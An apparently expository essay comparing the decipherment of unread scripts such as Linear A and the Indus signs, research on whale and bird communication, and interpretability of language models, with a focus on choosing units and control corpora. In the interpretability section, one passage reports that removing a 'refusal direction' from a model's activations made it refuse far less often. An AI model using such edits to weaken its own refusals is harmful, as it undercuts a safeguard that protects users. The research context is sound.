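# What script decipherment and animal communication research can teach interpretability

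## What each field is trying to read, and what it has to work with

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a neural network's internal states represent. Those states are long lists of numbers, and training produces no explanation of what they mean. Two older fields have a similar problem. Epigraphers, who study ancient inscriptions, try to decipher writing systems that nobody alive can read, and biologists try to find out what the calls, songs and clicks of other species do. Researchers in all three fields propose readings, which assign sounds, meanings or functions to the items they have found, but they can't ask anyone whether a reading is right. The fields differ in what counts as success, and even more in the material they have to work with.

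### Scripts and languages

A script is a set of written signs used to record a language, and the two come apart easily. People write a great many unrelated languages in the Roman alphabet. Greek shows the reverse: Bronze Age scribes wrote it in Linear B, a syllabary (a script whose signs stand for syllables), Cypriots later wrote it in a syllabary of their own, and the mainland adopted the alphabet. Someone facing an unread text may therefore lack the script, the language or both. Ignace Gelb and Robert Whiting built a classification on this in 1975, and Ferrara and Tamburini (2022), in *Advanced Techniques for the Decipherment of Ancient Scripts*, supply cases for each type:

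- **Type 0, both known.** The work is mere transcription.
- **Type I, known language in an unknown script.** Ugaritic and Old Persian were problems of this kind. Scholars try sound values on the signs, often with the help of a bilingual text, until words of the known language appear.
- **Type II, unknown language in a known script.** Hittite and Sumerian yielded because the same cuneiform script also recorded Akkadian, in generous quantity. Eteocretan, a language of ancient Crete, has not: scholars can pronounce it, but too little of it survives.
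- **Type III, both unknown.** The usual example is the Phaistos Disk, a single clay disk from Crete with fewer than 250 signs on it. Ferrara and Tamburini think no decipherment is possible from so little.

*A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean* (Braović, Krstinić and colleagues, 2024) points out that the categories have no sharp boundaries. It puts Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, under Type II because many of its signs recur in Linear B, which Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952, and scholars apply the Linear B sound values to them. A blog post, AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), counts 60 shared syllable signs and 13 others with no accepted value. A specialist can therefore pronounce much of a Linear A tablet but understand almost none of it. Etruscan is in much the same position. Scholars can read its alphabet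 but have barely reconstructed its grammar, and Ferrara and Tamburini decline to call that a decipherment.

Fewer than 2,000 Linear A inscriptions survive, compared with roughly 3,000 for Linear B when it was deciphered. Carvers cut the Indus signs into small stone seals some 4,000 years ago, in what is now Pakistan and northwest India. The Long Now Foundation counts about 4,000 Indus inscriptions. But according to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), a typical Indus text is about five signs long, there is no bilingual text, and nobody knows the language. Some scholars doubt that the signs record a language at all.

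Results as of late 2026 fit these types fairly closely. Progress can be quick where somebody already knows the language. Epigraphers can now read about 85% of Maya glyphs, and that decipherment took off once scholars accepted that the script might record ancestors of living Maya languages. Ithaca, a neural network for damaged Greek inscriptions, restored missing text with 62% accuracy, while experts reached 25% alone and 72% when using it. Even an elaborate cipher hides a language that people still read. Kitson (2026), in *'Mixed feelings' as AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, reported in October that an AI system needed only hours to solve a coded wartime letter of Napoleon's that nobody had solved in over 200 years.

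Unknown languages have not been deciphered this way, and neither Linear A nor the Indus script has an accepted decipherment. In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, announced a Semitic reading of Linear A. Linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were then reviewing it, according to an AI Clambake post by a writer who knows Di Mino socially. In November the data scientist Siva Raj announced that work with the AI assistant Claude had made nearly two-thirds of the Indus inscriptions readable as Old Tamil. A critic then ran Japanese through the same code and got a "reading" of a seal that Raj had read as Old Tamil.

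### Signals, receivers and functions

Biologists start with the signal, a narrower notion than meaning. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) uses Thom Scott-Phillips's definition, under which an act or structure is a signal if it affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. A predator's height may frighten a smaller animal, but height did not evolve to do that, so it is only a cue. Pushing another animal is coercion, because the animal's response is not an adaptation to being pushed. A dog's bared teeth were once a cue that it was about to bite. Animals that noticed the cue could flee or threaten back in time, and selection on both sides then turned it into a threat signal.

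The function of a signal, in this usage, is the effect that explains why it evolved, a definition that doesn't mention information. Half of the evidence for a function comes from the receiver, the animal that perceives the signal and responds. Vervet monkeys have distinct alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and the monkeys that hear them hide in the way that suits the predator. When they hear the eagle call, they look up, even if no eagle is in sight. Smit describes a long dispute over whether the caller therefore *means* "eagle" or intends to inform anyone, but the function of the call is clear enough whichever side is right. So a biologist, unlike an epigrapher, can finish a good piece of work without translating anything.

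Sperm whales are currently the most discussed case. They exchange codas, rhythmic series of clicks lasting less than two seconds, which young whales appear to learn from others. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, used a dataset of about 22 coda types, the two most common of which made up 65% of all recorded codas. Overlapping calls spoiled many recordings, and the rarer types had too few examples to use, so the team trained its model on 2,209 examples. There is evidence that codas signal identity, but nobody knows what a particular coda conveys beyond that.

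Researchers know more about the structure of codas. *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (Sharma et al., 2024) describes each coda as a combination of four features: rhythm (the relative spacing of the clicks), tempo (which of several standard durations it has), rubato (a gradual drift in duration from one coda to the next) and ornamentation (an extra click). *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (November 2025) adds differences in sound quality that combine fairly freely with the click patterns. In July 2026, work from Project CETI, which aims to translate codas, provided evidence that the whales change them when ships are near (covered in National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls*, 2026). Biologists have got closer to something one could call a meaning in other species. The Earth Species Project,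 which applies machine learning to animal communication, cites findings that elephants address one another with distinct names and that female belugas have a call to bring back wandering calves.

### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for each position in the text. That list is the activation at that layer and position.

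A feature is a direction or pattern in activations that researchers propose as a unit of what the network represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, treats features as the basic units of representation. As a toy example of a direction, suppose each activation had only three numbers, and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) tracked whether a noun is plural. To measure how far an activation points in that direction, one multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the products. If the word *dogs* gives the activation (5, 2.5, 1), the result is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 + 0 × 1 = 5. If *dog* gives (4, −3, 1), the result is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0. The feature is a weighted mixture of the first two numbers, so someone who inspected the numbers one at a time could easily miss it.

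Researchers rarely know the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of feature directions and learns to rebuild each activation from a few of them. In the toy case it might rebuild *dogs* as 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2.5 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1). Real dictionaries usually hold many more directions than an activation has numbers, because networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Training keeps nearly all of the dictionary entries at zero for any one input. The autoencoder gets no labels, so a person or another model later looks at the texts on which an entry is active and proposes a name for it.

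A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict labels that researchers have chosen in advance. They might train it on activations for a few thousand nouns marked singular or plural, then test it on nouns that weren't in the training set. If it predicts their labels correctly, the activations carry that information. In the doctoral thesis *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin (2025) objects that this shows what can be predicted from a representation, not how the representation is organised. It also doesn't show that the network uses the information.

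To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers use activation edits, in which they change, remove or swap part of an activation and observe what the network does. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the activation for *dogs* leaves (2, −1.5, 1), which scores zero for plural. If the model now continues "the dogs" with *runs* instead of *run*, it was using that direction to make the verb agree with the noun. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a real example from earlier work, the refusal direction. Removing it from a model's activations made the model refuse requests much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more often.

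David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes theories on which a state represents whatever it carries information about from theories on which its content depends on how the system uses it. Probes and lists of activating texts provide evidence of what a state carries information about, while edits provide evidence of how the system uses it. Chalmers also warns against treating a list of active features as a translation. If features for *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and even the full sentence would not show whether it is a goal, a belief or a supposition.

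By 2026 researchers had found internal counterparts for many human categories, including sentiment, truth, location, grammatical number and personality traits, and had changed models' behaviour by editing several of them. Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, turn an activation directly into a written description. Pierucci and colleagues observe that there is still no accepted theory of how meaning is laid out inside these models. Some autoencoder features also correlate closely with a property of the input but have little effect on what the network computes.

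### The three cases side by side

| | Linear A | Sperm whale codas | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amount of data** | Fewer than 2,000 inscriptions; more only if someone digs them up | Thousands of recorded codas, most of them of a few types; recording continues | As many activations as researchers care to compute, on any text they choose |
| **Available anchors** | Sound values carried back from Linear B; no bilingual text | Who called, where, and what the animals were doing | Inputs and outputs in human language; labelled examples on demand |
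| **Possibility of intervention** | None | Playback of calls, within practical and ethical limits | Any activation, any number of times, with all else held fixed |
| **Known relatives** | Script: Linear B. Language: none established | Only distant ones, such as dolphin whistles | The human text it learned from; other networks |
| **Can anyone confirm an answer?** | No; new finds can only support or embarrass a reading | No; the whales' responses can support a proposed function | No; nobody designed the features, though edits can test predictions about them |

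On the first four rows, interpretability researchers are far better placed. They can run the model again when they need more data, while a decipherer may wait decades for another tablet. But they can read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers represent. On the last row, the three fields are in nearly the same position.

### Who has made the comparison, and what for

Interpretability researchers more often compare their work to reverse engineering software than to decipherment. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", compares it to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the network's parameters corresponding to the program's binary code. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term, traces this comparison to Olah's writing of 2015 and notes how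 well it has lasted. The main alternative is neuroscience. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), leading figures have called the field a neuroscience of artificial networks. Both comparisons direct attention to mechanism, meaning which part does what, while the comparison with unread languages is more about content.

That comparison has precedents in philosophy. In 1960, W. V. Quine described "radical translation", the task of translating an unknown language using only its speakers' behaviour. Donald Davidson extended the task to beliefs and desires in 1973. In David Lewis's 1974 version, the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis conceded that this was not a real-life task, since nobody knows that much about a person. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* points out that we do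 have nearly that much knowledge of a neural network.

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) developed an early practical version in *Translating Neuralese*. They studied artificial agents, such as two simulated cars at a crossing, that had learned to coordinate by sending each other lists of numbers. They treated these messages as a foreign language with no bilingual speakers, and counted a message and an English phrase as equivalent if both led a listener to the same beliefs about the situation. They wanted people to be able to understand the agents and cooperate with them.

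Beguš and colleagues used interpretability on whale communication. They trained a network to imitate codas while encoding information in a five-bit code, then set each bit to extreme values and measured what changed in the clicks it generated. One bit controlled both the number of clicks and how regular they were, so the team proposed both properties as candidates for what whales encode. This inference assumes that whatever helps a network imitate codas also matters to whales. The method had recovered known structure from recordings of human speech, which gives it some support, but a network may well use regularities that no whale attends to.

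Conklin aims to describe how representations are organised by using something people already understand, language. The thesis treats language as a mapping from meanings to forms and a network as a mapping from inputs to activations, and measures the same properties in both. These include regularity, which is how predictably a property appears across the whole system, and variation, which is how much its form changes with context. Models with less capacity tended towards more regular systems, while larger ones had room for more variation by context. This fits research on how limited memory makes human learners regularise. Conklin does not use animal calls for the comparison, on the grounds that animals have a finite repertoire while language extends to new situations.

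Pierucci and colleagues, writing in September 2026, choose animals because their signals remain untranslated. They argue more broadly that models may contain concepts humans lack, and they want a precedent for mapping structure first and translating later. They cite the features Sharma and colleagues found in whale codas, networks that measure long-range dependencies in Bengalese finch song, and a model that identified notes, syllables and phrases in canary song without labels. These examples do provide a precedent, but a narrower one than it may seem. Another of their examples, a model of dolphin sounds, recovered whistle categories that biologists had already established, so the result could be checked but was hardly a blind discovery. The structure found in whale codas was new, but it has not led to a translation.

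In the same month, *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates* (Cordivari, 2026) retested the public data behind the four coda features, two of which, rubato and ornamentation, only make sense within an exchange. One whale answered another within two seconds in 13.6% of adjacent coda pairs, compared with the 23.4% expected from shuffling each whale's own pauses. Overlapping codas were much more common than chance would predict. The result assumes that the whales were within about 750 metres of each other on average, since sound takes time to reach the recorder. If the result holds, the common picture of whales taking turns, much as people do in conversation, was wrong before anyone attempted a translation.

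## Deciding whether there is anything to read

A decipherer who assigns sounds to signs assumes that the signs record a language. Heraldry, mathematical notation and Scout badges use signs with settled meanings, but none records speech, so nobody could decipher them into a language. The assumption therefore needs its own evidence. Scholars have argued about this most extensively in the case of the Indus signs.

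### The Indus dispute

The first Indus seal turned up in the 1870s, and for 130 years nearly everyone took its signs for writing. *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* (Farmer, Sproat and Witzel, 2004) argued that this was a mistake, mainly because the texts are so short. The 2,905 objects in the standard catalogue carry 4.6 signs on average, fewer than 1% of inscriptions have ten or more, and the longest on a single surface has 17. Only 21 or 22 inscriptions survive in Linear Elamite, the script of the Indus people's nearest literate neighbours, but most of them are longer than the longest Indus text.

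The usual defence is that Indus scribes wrote long texts on bark, palm leaf or cloth, which rotted. Farmer and colleagues reply that other peoples who wrote on perishable materials also left longer texts on durable ones, especially on broken pots, which were free and needed no preparation. Indus potsherds carry even fewer signs than the average Indus object. Farmer and colleagues suggest that the signs worked like the emblems of the ancient Near East, which served religious and political purposes without recording speech. In a notice published with the paper, *$10,000 Prize Announced by Farmer, Sproat, and Witzel*, they promised $10,000 and a public admission that their model was false to anyone who found a genuine Indus inscription of at least 50 signs.

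The shortness of the inscriptions is only circumstantial evidence that the signs are not writing, since literate people also put names and titles on seals. Several specialists published point-by-point rebuttals, and the debate then turned to statistics.

### Conditional entropy

Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2009), in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, started from the observation that languages are neither rigid nor random in their order. After a given letter or word, some continuations are likely and others rare. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the next sign is for someone who knows the present one:

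C = −Σᵢ P(i) Σⱼ P(j|i) ln P(j|i)

Here P(i) is the frequency of sign i, and P(j|i) is the probability that sign j immediately follows sign i. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The sequence A B A C A B A C A contains eight neighbouring pairs. A comes first in four of them, and is followed by B twice and by C twice, so the uncertainty after A is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = 0.69 nats. B and C each come first in two pairs and are always followed by A, so the uncertainty after them is zero. The average uncertainty, weighted by how often each sign comes first, is ½ × 0.69 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 0 = 0.35 nats. If the signs always ran A B C A B C, the average would be 0. If all three signs were equally likely to come next, whatever the current sign, it would be ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three signs.

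Rao and colleagues applied the measure to 1,548 lines of Indus text containing about 7,000 signs. They compared the text with English, Sumerian, Old Tamil, Vedic Sanskrit and two artificial corpora, one in which every sign was equally likely to follow every other and one in which each sign had a single fixed successor. They calculated the measure for the 20 most common signs, then the 40 most common, and so on, to produce a curve for each corpus. The Indus curve ran between those for English letters and English words, close to Sumerian and Old Tamil and far from both artificial corpora. DNA and protein sequences had higher values, and a Fortran program had lower ones. The team concluded that the result increased the probability that the signs record a language.

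Richard Sproat, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, objected that hardly any real sign system would behave like either artificial corpus. If each sign had a fixed successor, the second sign would add no information. Equal frequencies are just as unlikely, because signs stand for things and some things come up more often than others. A random source can also have very unequal frequencies. Suppose each sign is drawn without regard to the previous one, with A appearing 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The resulting sequence has no order, but its conditional entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64 nats, well between the extremes of 0 and 1.10. Sproat's *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices of the General Science Journals* (2010) reports that 400 signs drawn independently, with suitably skewed frequencies, fit the Indus curve very well.

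Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2010), in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language*, called this a straw man, because they had never said that entropy alone was enough. They treated it as one piece of evidence among several. The signs are arranged in lines, usually run from right to left, often carry small added marks as letters do in later Indian scripts, and appear on many kinds of object. They come in unusual orders on objects found in Mesopotamia and the Gulf, as if they recorded something different there. The team compared this reasoning to identifying a tiger in a dim jungle by its stripes. The animal might be a zebra or a man in a costume, but the stripes still make a tiger more likely. They also used a second measure, block entropy, which covers runs of up to six signs, and said that Sproat's random sequences failed to reproduce the Indus results on it.

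But stripes are evidence of a tiger only if tigers have them more often than the other things that might be in the jungle. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. Here it is the probability of the observation if the signs record a language, divided by its probability if they don't. If 80% of writing systems and 80% of emblem systems fall in the same entropy band, the ratio is 1, and finding the Indus signs in that band is not evidence either way. The second percentage has to come from actual emblem systems. DNA and Fortran are poor substitutes because nobody had proposed that the Indus seals were either.

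*A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (Sproat, 2014) compared fourteen samples of writing with seven nonlinguistic systems, including totem poles, Pennsylvania German barn stars, weather-forecast icons and the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones. The two groups were thoroughly mixed on both entropy measures. The boundary stones, which Rao and colleagues had cited as an example of rigid order, had the highest conditional entropy of all, and Chinese had the lowest. Twenty-one corpora are too few to estimate the likelihood ratio, but nothing in them suggests it is far from 1.

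Sproat also measured repetition by taking the signs that repeat an earlier sign in the same text and calculating what share of them stand directly next to the sign they repeat. The share is 0.86 for barn stars, 0.035 for English letters and 0.58 for a sample of Indus seals. Of 100 classifiers trained on this and other measures, 98 classified the Indus signs as non-linguistic. However, the repetition measure partly tracks text length, as Sproat acknowledges. It also wrongly placed Sumerian with the non-linguistic systems, at 0.67, because the Sumerian sample consisted of short pieces. So the statistical case against Indus writing depends partly on the texts being short, which was already the main argument in 2004.

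### SIGIL, an invented system with no language in it

Sproat's boundary stones have known meanings, but there are fewer than a thousand signs on them. Raghavendra's *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (August 2026) presents a larger control, SIGIL, a program that generates seal inscriptions for a fictional Bronze Age administration. The program builds each text from optional blocks: an opening emblem, a dedication to a god, an office, a list of goods and a closing seal. One text has signs for the god Tortoise-Flood, the potters' guild, grain and a tally of one, followed by a closing emblem. Its recorded meaning is that a potter under that god is entitled to one measure of grain. No sign stands for a sound, a word or part of a word, so there is no sentence in any language to recover. The main corpus has 3,000 texts averaging 4.57 signs, about the length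 of real Indus texts.

Before scoring anything, Raghavendra drew up a census of 54 statistical methods that researchers had applied to the Indus signs. A method qualified for exact scoring if its published Indus result could be reproduced from public data and the publication gave a rule for deciding the outcome. Only six qualified. Raghavendra reconstructed another 18 whose descriptions left out important details, and treated 14 as descriptive because they had no decision rule. Another ten lacked necessary data or thresholds, and six were out of scope. SIGIL got the same outcome as the Indus signs on all six exact tests.

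The six matches between the SIGIL and Indus corpora don't refute anyone, because, as Raghavendra says, none of these outcomes is evidence for language. One test is Sproat's repetition measure, which puts both corpora among the non-linguistic systems (0.646 for SIGIL and 0.575 for Indus). Two others use the uneven distribution of signs at the ends of texts to infer the direction of writing, and correctly give right to left. The last three test closely related models of word frequency, and both corpora fit all of them badly.

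The reconstructions matter more because they include the measures used to argue that the Indus signs are writing. SIGIL's conditional entropy is 3.61 nats, between English letters at 2.42 and English words at 3.92, the same range where Rao and colleagues found the Indus signs. Its block entropy for runs of six signs is 2.55 on the normalised scale, close to the 2.49 for English words. So a system of emblems can produce the language-like curve that Rao and colleagues said random sequences could not. Short texts and repeated templates account for some of the resemblance.

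SIGIL also suggests that local gods could be enough to explain the odd sign orders on Indus objects found abroad. Rao and colleagues had suggested that these texts might record a different subject or a different language. SIGIL includes a trading outpost with 350 texts and two cults of its own. A statistical model trained on the main corpus gave the typical outpost text a probability of zero, mostly because 53% of the outpost texts contained something absent from its training data.

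Rob Lee and colleagues had used a classifier to argue that Pictish symbols were writing. It did even worse as a test for language. It labelled SIGIL a syllabic script, and gave the same label to all 27 variants that Raghavendra generated with different settings. Sproat had earlier obtained that label for a series of dice throws.

### Reading the same texts in three languages

Farmer and colleagues warned in 2004 that anyone who invents enough rules can produce a half-convincing reading of ancient signs in any language, even if the signs never recorded one. Raghavendra tested this on SIGIL with a procedure modelled on a 2024 claim to have read the Indus signs as Sanskrit. A search program assigns each sign a letter, which several signs can share, and then keeps adjusting this key so that as many texts as possible divide completely into dictionary words. One text, for example, is a single sign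 for the god Ibex-Flood. The English key turns it into *i*, which counts as a full reading because *i* is in the word list. The Sanskrit key turns it into a vowel that the dictionary defines as the name of that vowel.

| Language | Readable, key fitted to all texts | Readable, held-out texts | Readable, random keys | Agreement between refitted keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.0% | 74.2% | 6.5% | 11.3% |
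| Sanskrit, strict rules | 88.1% | 61.0% | 5.8% | not given |
| Sanskrit, relaxed rules | 97.1% | 93.2% | 27.9% | 9.3% |
| Tamil | 67.7% | 44.1% | 9.5% | 12.1% |

For the held-out column, the program fitted a new key to 70% of the texts and tested it on 454 others. No inscription was in both groups. The random-key figures are averages over 20 keys. For the last column, the program fitted six keys to different resamples of the texts, and the figure is the average share of signs that had the same value in two keys.

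Much of the 93% score on unseen texts comes from the relaxed rules, so it is weaker evidence for Sanskrit than it might seem to someone who had tried no other language. The rules allow an optional *a* after consonants, treat related sounds as interchangeable and add mechanically generated word endings, which expands the dictionary from about 165,000 forms to 2.66 million. With that much freedom, even random keys make 28% of the texts readable. The fitted keys do far better, but they assign different sounds to the same signs. For signs that occur only once or twice, two relaxed Sanskrit keys match 1.6% of the time, below the 2% expected from guessing among 49 sound values.

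A simpler check was to shuffle the signs within each text and apply the same strict Sanskrit key. The key still divided 86% of the shuffled texts into dictionary words, compared with 88% of the unshuffled texts, so it was not recovering spelling.

Raghavendra designed SIGIL with the published statistics in view, so it isn't surprising that it reproduces them. That is legitimate in a counterexample, because if one of these statistics guaranteed language, nobody could build a non-language that had it. But one purpose-built counterexample shows only that such a system is possible, not how often real emblem systems behave like this. It therefore gives no likelihood ratio, and some of the measures could still be useful if languages passed them much more often than emblem systems did. The 27 variants share one basic design, and the reconstructed methods depend on choices that another researcher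 might make differently. Raghavendra draws no conclusion about what the Indus signs are. Sproat's small collection is still the better evidence of how common such results are among real sign systems, and its entropy results agree with SIGIL's.

### Word-like frequencies in whale song

Biologists have also found statistics that resemble those of language. The best known is Zipf's law. In its simplest form, the second most common word in a text occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure* (Arnon, Kirby and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in eight years of humpback whale recordings.

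The researchers first had to divide the songs into parts, using a method from research on how infants find words in continuous speech. Each sound in a word makes the next fairly predictable, and this predictability drops at the boundary between words. The researchers cut the songs at similar drops, and the frequencies of the resulting parts closely followed Zipf's law. Scientific American reports that none of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data fit the law nearly as well.

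The shuffled data rule out the explanation that the whale pattern came merely from some sounds being more common than others, since such a pattern would have survived shuffling. *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of control to sequences of colours made by people, keeping the length of every sequence and the total count of every element but destroying the order. Because shuffling destroys every kind of order at once, it can't show whether the order came from anything like language.

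A learned system without meaning is a better control for that question. *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* (2024) reports an experiment in which people played a memory game, with sequences passed from one player to the next. Neither the sequences nor their parts meant anything, and nobody told the players to look for patterns. The sequences still came to have recurring parts, with frequencies strikingly like those of words.

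This supports Arnon and colleagues' own explanation, which is that sequences with common, recurring parts are easier to learn, so animals or people who learn from one another tend to preserve them. In Hebrew University's *Whale Song Has Structure Similar to Human Language*, the researchers compare the song to music, which has similar statistics without linguistic meaning, and say that nobody yet knows whether whales notice these parts. *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song* (2024) reports an equally close fit in a small songbird, within the range for human languages, but draws no strong conclusion from this because researchers still disagree about what causes the law. Such patterns can help a biologist choose which sounds to study, but they are not evidence of function.

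### Networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability researchers know from the start that a trained language model has learned something, because it predicts text and a network with random weights can't. They can be much less sure that a particular tool's findings are part of what the model learned.

Researchers often use language models to name a sparse autoencoder's features and to check the names. A model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description. The same model or another then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and accurate predictions earn a high score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) ran autoencoders on Pythia language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings the random networks scored about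 as well as the trained ones. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of both about equally well.

One likely reason is that even a random network receives real text. Its weights consistently turn *dog* into one arbitrary list of numbers and *treaty* into another, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active on *dog*. The description "the word *dog*" is then accurate for the input and will predict new cases well, but it can't describe anything the network has learned, because the network hasn't been trained. The high score has much the same cause as SIGIL's language-like entropy. In both cases, the regularities are real but come from something other than what the researcher is interested in.

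Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient, and recommend routine comparison with random networks and measures of how abstract a feature is. Measuring abstractness makes sense if the explanation above is right, since random weights should yield features for single words far more easily than a feature for, say, sarcasm in any wording. Their result doesn't show that the features of trained models are spurious, because similar average scores may hide a minority of features that only training produces. It also doesn't count against findings that rest on activation edits, such as the refusal direction, because an untrained network has no refusal behavior for an edit to remove.

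Randomising the network tests whether the model's training affected the score. A researcher can instead keep the trained network and give the autoencoder random directions, which tests whether the autoencoder's training affected it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies how autoencoders perform against random baselines.

### Which control corpus to use

A control corpus should resemble the real data in as many ways as possible but lack the property the researcher claims to have found. The easiest way to choose one is to ask what else could have produced the result, then find or build data in which only that other cause is present.

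| Claim | Control that is too weak alone | Control that tests the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The signs record a language | Signs in random or completely fixed order | Emblem systems with similar text lengths, numbers of signs and frequencies |
| This key reads the texts | Random keys | Keys fitted with equal effort to other languages, and to texts that record none |
| The parts of a song carry meaning | The same song, shuffled | Learned sequences that have no meaning |
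| The model learned this feature | Random numbers in place of activations | The same network with random weights, given the same texts |

The weak controls are still worth running, because a result that fails even those can be dismissed. Good controls are easiest for interpretability researchers, who can keep the network's design and the input text the same and change only the training. Nobody can check what the Indus seals would look like if the civilisation had had no writing.

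A method also has to give correct results on data that do have the property. When Raghavendra gave Lee's classifier a corpus of English words, the classifier identified the words as letters, and the test for writing direction suggested that English runs from right to left.

A single control can show that a result is possible without the property being tested for, but estimating how strongly the result supports that property requires many controls. Suppose that 18 of 20 known writing systems pass a test, and 6 of 20 comparable emblem systems also pass. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so a pass would raise the probability of writing from 50% to 75% if writing and emblems had seemed equally likely beforehand.

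## Choosing the units: signs, calls and features

Anyone who counts signs must first decide which marks are the same sign. In the Roman alphabet, a short tail makes Q a different letter from O, while the printed *a* and the handwritten *ɑ* are the same letter in different shapes. English readers were taught this, but a decipherer starts with only shapes, a biologist with continuous sound, and an interpretability researcher with lists of numbers with no marked boundaries between features. The researcher's final list of units is called the inventory, and every frequency, entropy and proposed reading depends on it.

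### Signs and their variants

Ferrara and Tamburini list six steps for deciphering a script without a bilingual text, and they think one unstable step is enough to prevent a decipherment. The first step is to make an inventory of the signs. Epigraphers collect every known inscription and decide which shapes are different signs and which are variants of the same sign. Several scripts still have no settled list. Many rongorongo signs, carved on Easter Island, are so alike that nobody can tell which differences matter. Cretan hieroglyphs on seals are so pictorial that it is hard to separate the writing from the decoration.

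Suppose six words survive in an unread script: TO, TQ, LO, LO, RQ and RQ. The letters here stand only for shapes, and Q may be a separate sign or the way some scribes wrote O.

| | O and Q as two signs | O and Q as one sign |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in the inventory | 5 | 4 |
| Share of the most common sign | 25% (O and Q equally) | 50% |
| Different words | 4 | 3 |
| Endings found after T | 2 | 1 |
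| Conditional entropy within words | 0.23 nats | 0 |

If O and Q are separate signs, T takes two endings, which could be grammatical, like those of *dog* and *dogs*. If they are the same sign, the apparent grammar is only a difference in handwriting. Merging them by mistake would hide a real ending. The counts alone can't show whether to merge them, but the tablets might. The shapes are probably variants if each scribe uses only one of them, and probably separate signs if the same scribe writes both TO and TQ on one tablet.

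Emmett Bennett identified the signs of Linear B in *The Pylos Tablets* (1951). He sorted the shapes that different scribes had written, separated the signs that spell words from those that stand for goods such as grain and livestock, and listed nearly 90 spelling signs. Ventris worked from that list, and scholars still refer to the signs by numbers based on it.

The number of distinct signs in a script suggests what they stand for, because a language has a few dozen distinct sounds, more syllables, and thousands of words. Braović and colleagues cite a rule that alphabets have no more than 36 signs and pure syllabaries have between 40 and 90, while scripts with hundreds or thousands of signs add many word signs to a smaller set of sound signs. Ferrara and Tamburini put the limit for alphabets at about 30 and say that syllabaries can have many hundreds. A count near 90 is therefore good evidence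 for a syllabary, but a count of 200 could fit either a large syllabary or a script with word signs.

The inference also assumes that the sign list is right. Iravatham Mahadevan's 1977 concordance has 417 Indus signs, and Bryan Wells later counted nearly 700. The archaeologist S. R. Rao broke compound signs into simpler ones and reduced the total to 62. Rao's list would suggest a syllabary under the rule that Braović and colleagues cite, while the other two would suggest a script with word signs, even though all three scholars studied much the same seals.

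### Codas as types, then as combinations

For decades, biologists sorted sperm whale codas into fixed types by the number of clicks and the gaps between them. The type 1+1+3 has two slow clicks and then three fast ones, and 5R1 is a short coda of five evenly spaced clicks. Biologists have identified about 150 types worldwide, 21 of them in the Caribbean. The types are useful units at least for telling clans apart, because whales from different clans use different ones.

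The 2024 paper *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* redescribed those 21 types. Sharma and colleagues used 8,719 codas recorded off Dominica between 2005 and 2018, from at least 60 whales in a clan of about 400. They divided each gap between clicks by the length of the whole coda. A coda with four gaps of 0.2 seconds then has the same rhythm as one with four gaps of 0.3 seconds, because every gap is a quarter of the total, though their tempos may differ. The team sorted the codas into 18 rhythms taken from earlier work and found that durations clustered around five values.

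The remaining variation includes rubato, a gradual drift in duration, and ornamentation, the addition of an extra click. Consecutive codas of the same type from one whale differed in duration by 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.08 seconds for random pairs of that type, which is evidence for rubato. Ornaments appear in about 4% of codas. The team counted a coda's last click as an ornament if the nearest coda within ten seconds had one click fewer. A six-click coda among five-click codas is therefore treated as a five-click coda with an ornament, but the same sound among other six-click codas is not. Ornamented codas resembled their neighbours more closely once the researchers removed the extra click, which supports this analysis.

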